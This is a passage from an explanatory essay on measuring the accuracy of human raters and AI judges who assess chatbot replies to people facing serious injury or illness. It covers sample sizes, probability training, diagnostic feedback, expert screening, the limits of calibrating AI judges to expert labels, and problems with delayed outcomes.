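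The original professional's squared error was 0.1875 higher than the layperson's for each of the 80 contented people and 0.5525 lower for each of the other 20. The average difference is 0.0395 in the layperson's favor and $s$ is 0.296, so with 100 cases the standard error is about 0.030. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.10, which includes zero, so even 100 people are too few to show that the layperson's uncorrected estimates are really better.

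For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ at the usual 5% level, we need roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

cases, which here is about 440. Smaller differences need even more. The doctors and nurses in *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* differed by 0.023 at 30 days. If $s$ were 0.2, a plausible guess, it would take about 590 patients to detect that reliably. The study had 1,833.

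One case can be very misleading. In a study by Mellers and colleagues, forecasters estimated the probability that government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. Such confrontations had happened in about 20% of similar periods, and the best forecasters started near that figure and lowered their estimates as time passed. Then, in December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted as such a confrontation. Training and teamwork both improved forecasts in general, but on this question trained teams did worse than untrained people working alone.

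Comparing professions or levels of experience also requires many raters, however many patients each one judges. White, Oostendorp and colleagues calculated in *Online training improves medical students' ability* that they needed 64 medical students in each of two groups to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. By the same calculation, detecting the 0.12 standard deviations that separated more and less experienced mental health clinicians would take about 1,090 clinicians in each group. Few developers could afford to recruit that many, but they could still detect large differences and remove raters who do far worse than the base rate.

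### Teaching people to give better probabilities

If training can improve raters, replacing them may be unnecessary. The best evidence comes from Mellers and colleagues, who randomly assigned different training to volunteers who then forecast political events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office. Probability training took about 45 minutes and taught people to ask how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

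Among people forecasting alone, those with this training had Brier scores 6% to 10% lower than those without it, depending on the year and how long the question had been open. For example, midway through a question's life in the first year, trained forecasters averaged 0.36 and untrained ones 0.40 on Brier's original scale, or about 0.18 and 0.20 on the scale used here. The training improved both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and the benefit lasted through a tournament of eight to ten months.

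That is a good result for 45 minutes, though it wouldn't make a very poor rater reliable. All the forecasters could also see how they were doing, and questions stayed open for only about three months on average. Someone who predicts contentment two years after an injury gets much slower feedback.

Feedback seems to help with some tasks in medicine. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (2023), Staal, Katarya and colleagues had interns in the Netherlands diagnose 20 chest X-rays. Some received no feedback, some learned whether each diagnosis was right, and some also received an explanation. All then diagnosed ten more without feedback.

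| | No feedback | Right or wrong | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Gap | 8 points too confident | 1 point too cautious | 4 points too cautious |

The gains in accuracy were large, at 0.79 and 0.86 standard deviations. The gap between confidence and accuracy also shrank, but mainly because the interns got better at reading X-rays. Staal and colleagues say they can't tell whether the interns also became better judges of their own ability.

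The main measure of calibration was R², the share of the variation in interns' accuracy that their confidence explained. It rose from 0.05 without feedback to 0.12 and 0.19 with it. But confidence can predict accuracy without matching it. If every intern were 30 points too confident, R² could still be 1.

Feedback didn't raise R² on difficult X-rays, but the test included too few of them to be conclusive. Staal and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which feedback on difficult cases didn't help. *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, which tested feedback on written cases, notes that doctors might respond differently with real patients.

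Training people to agree with experts is easier. White, Oostendorp and colleagues showed medical students how the best performers on the palliative care test weighed signs such as irregular breathing. The students spent a median of less than three minutes on the material. Afterwards, their estimates of the chance of death were about 3.4 percentage points closer to the experts' than those of untrained students. Two weeks later, there was no clear difference between the two groups.

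The patients in this trial were hypothetical, so there were no outcomes to show who was right, though the experts had earned their status on real cases. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* advises doctors to record their predictions and check them periodically, but notes that nobody has yet tested whether such deliberate practice makes prognoses more accurate.

### How one company chooses its experts

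Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, screens its experts before they join a panel. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which candidates judge both ambiguous cases and cases the company has already scored. The company assesses candidates on how thorough and disciplined their reasoning is, not on whether their answers match its own. It also prefers people whose work regularly exposes their conclusions to challenge.

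Reading a candidate's reasoning has advantages over checking her answers against a key. If the key contains only other experts' opinions, it would favor candidates who share those opinions, including the mistaken ones. Her reasoning can reveal that she ignored half the file, treated a guess as a fact or reached the right answer by luck. It could also identify a doctor who predicts misery for a paralyzed man after considering only his paralysis.

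But careful reasoning from a false belief can look excellent. An emergency doctor might weigh the severity of an injury, the risk of complications and the patient's age, admit what she doesn't know, and still give a 30% chance that the patient will be content when 80% of such patients are. She would pass a test of reasoning, particularly if the examiners shared her belief. Only the patients' own answers could show that she was wrong. The screening also can't show whether outcomes she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

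Goldfarb and colleagues cite Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition and suggest that important tasks in healthcare and several other fields may meet them. Some tasks do, but a developer needs to know whether the particular task does. Forum AI's published results so far concern news, where people can look up the answers to some questions. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes its news benchmark, in which fact-checkers compare claims with outside sources. When screening medical experts, a developer could add a similar check by including some past patients whose later lives it knows about.

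### AI judges that copy experts

Experts are too expensive to rate every answer, so Forum AI builds AI judges to imitate them. Two experts first label the same material, and a senior expert settles their disagreements. Engineers then adjust the AI judge until its labels match the agreed ones. Goldfarb and colleagues call this calibration, but a judge can be calibrated in this sense without its ratings matching what actually happens.

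The first requirement is that the experts agree with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67. The second is that the AI judge reaches an F1 score above 0.70 on new cases. F1 combines the share of the judge's flags that are correct with the share of cases needing a flag that it catches. The experts reached an alpha of 0.72 and the judge an F1 of 0.86 on whether a news answer is politically neutral.

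Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their expert-guided judge with AI agents that had invented their own standards for news sources. The judge's agreement with experts about which sources were bad, measured by kappa, was 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for the agents. This is strong evidence that engineers can transfer experts' standards to an AI, but weak evidence that the standards are right, because the comparison treated the experts' labels as the correct answers. Goldfarb and colleagues note that expert consensus isn't objective truth and that another equally qualified panel might have produced different labels.

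An AI judge trained to match experts can learn their errors. Suppose doctors reject 30 of 100 replies to newly paralyzed people. Ten of the 30 are medically wrong, and the other 20 are accurate but seem too hopeful to the doctors. An AI judge that learns to reject all 30 agrees with the doctors on every reply. Another judge that rejects only the ten bad replies agrees 80% of the time, so engineers trying to increase agreement would adjust it until it wrongly rejected the 20 accurate replies too.

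Statistical corrections have the same limitation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to adjust for an AI judge's errors, using a sample that humans have also labeled. If the judge approves a share $q_1$ of good answers and rejects a share $q_0$ of bad ones, and approves a share $p$ overall, the true share of good answers is

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

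For example, if a judge approves 90% of good answers, rejects 70% of bad ones and approves 72% of all answers, we would estimate that 70% are good. But the human labels determine which answers count as good when we calculate $q_0$ and $q_1$, so the 70% is an estimate of the share the humans would approve. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which presents a method for reducing AI judges' biases, states that the method inherits the limitations of the human labels. The method may also fail to protect groups missing from those labels.

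Using several AI judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. If every pair had that correlation and the judges were equally accurate, averaging ten of them would reduce random error only as much as averaging

$$\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

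independent judges. In another test, which *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes, taking a majority vote of five copies of a small model raised accuracy from 46.3% to only 48.2%.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. For questions about welfare, those examples should come from patients' reports or later outcomes wherever possible. Dubois and colleagues recommend Brier scores and calibration checks for questions with an objective answer, and agreement between raters for subjective questions, in which they include harmfulness. Harmfulness is sometimes subjective, but whether a reply made people less likely to seek treatment is a factual question, and a developer who treats it as subjective may never check the answer.

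### When outcomes are late, unclear or missing

A developer that releases a new model every few months can't wait two years to learn how its users are doing. It can instead test raters on old cases whose outcomes are already known, such as files from 2023. This works less well if treatment or support has changed since then.

For new cases, the developer could measure how people are doing after a few weeks or months, but early results can mislead. Among the brain injury patients who were fully dependent at three months, more than a third later regained some independence, so a test that ended at three months would have given better scores to raters who were too pessimistic. In one experiment, people felt happier right after talking to a chatbot, but the longer British trial of AI advice found no lasting benefit. Before relying on an early measure, a developer should use older data to check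 how well it predicts the later one.

Unpredictable events in people's lives increase the number of cases raters need to judge, but they don't make the comparison between raters unfair. For example, a man may call his life bad two years after an injury because his wife has left him. No rater could have foreseen this from his file, and it affects the results of everyone who judged his case.

The objection is stronger when raters judge advice. If someone follows a chatbot's advice and does well, they might have done just as well without it. Completed randomized trials partly solve this problem, because people were assigned to treatments or advice at random. A developer could show raters what each group received, hide the results and ask which group did better.

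However, even a trial with thousands of participants provides only one such question. Someone guessing at random would get at least 14 out of 20 right about 6% of the time, so 20 trials would barely distinguish a good rater from a lucky one. Raters may also remember the published results, and an AI judge may have been trained on them. Finally, people who volunteer for trials may differ from people who ask a chatbot for help.

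For some new uses, such as a chatbot that talks to someone every day for years, there are no completed cases to test raters on. A developer can test them on a similar question with known outcomes, perhaps how people fared after long-term therapy, but skill at one task may not carry over to the other. The developer can also have raters record probabilities now for how things will turn out for users and, with the users' permission, ask them later what happened. Until those answers arrive, the developer can report that clinicians preferred a reply, but not that it was better for the people who received it.
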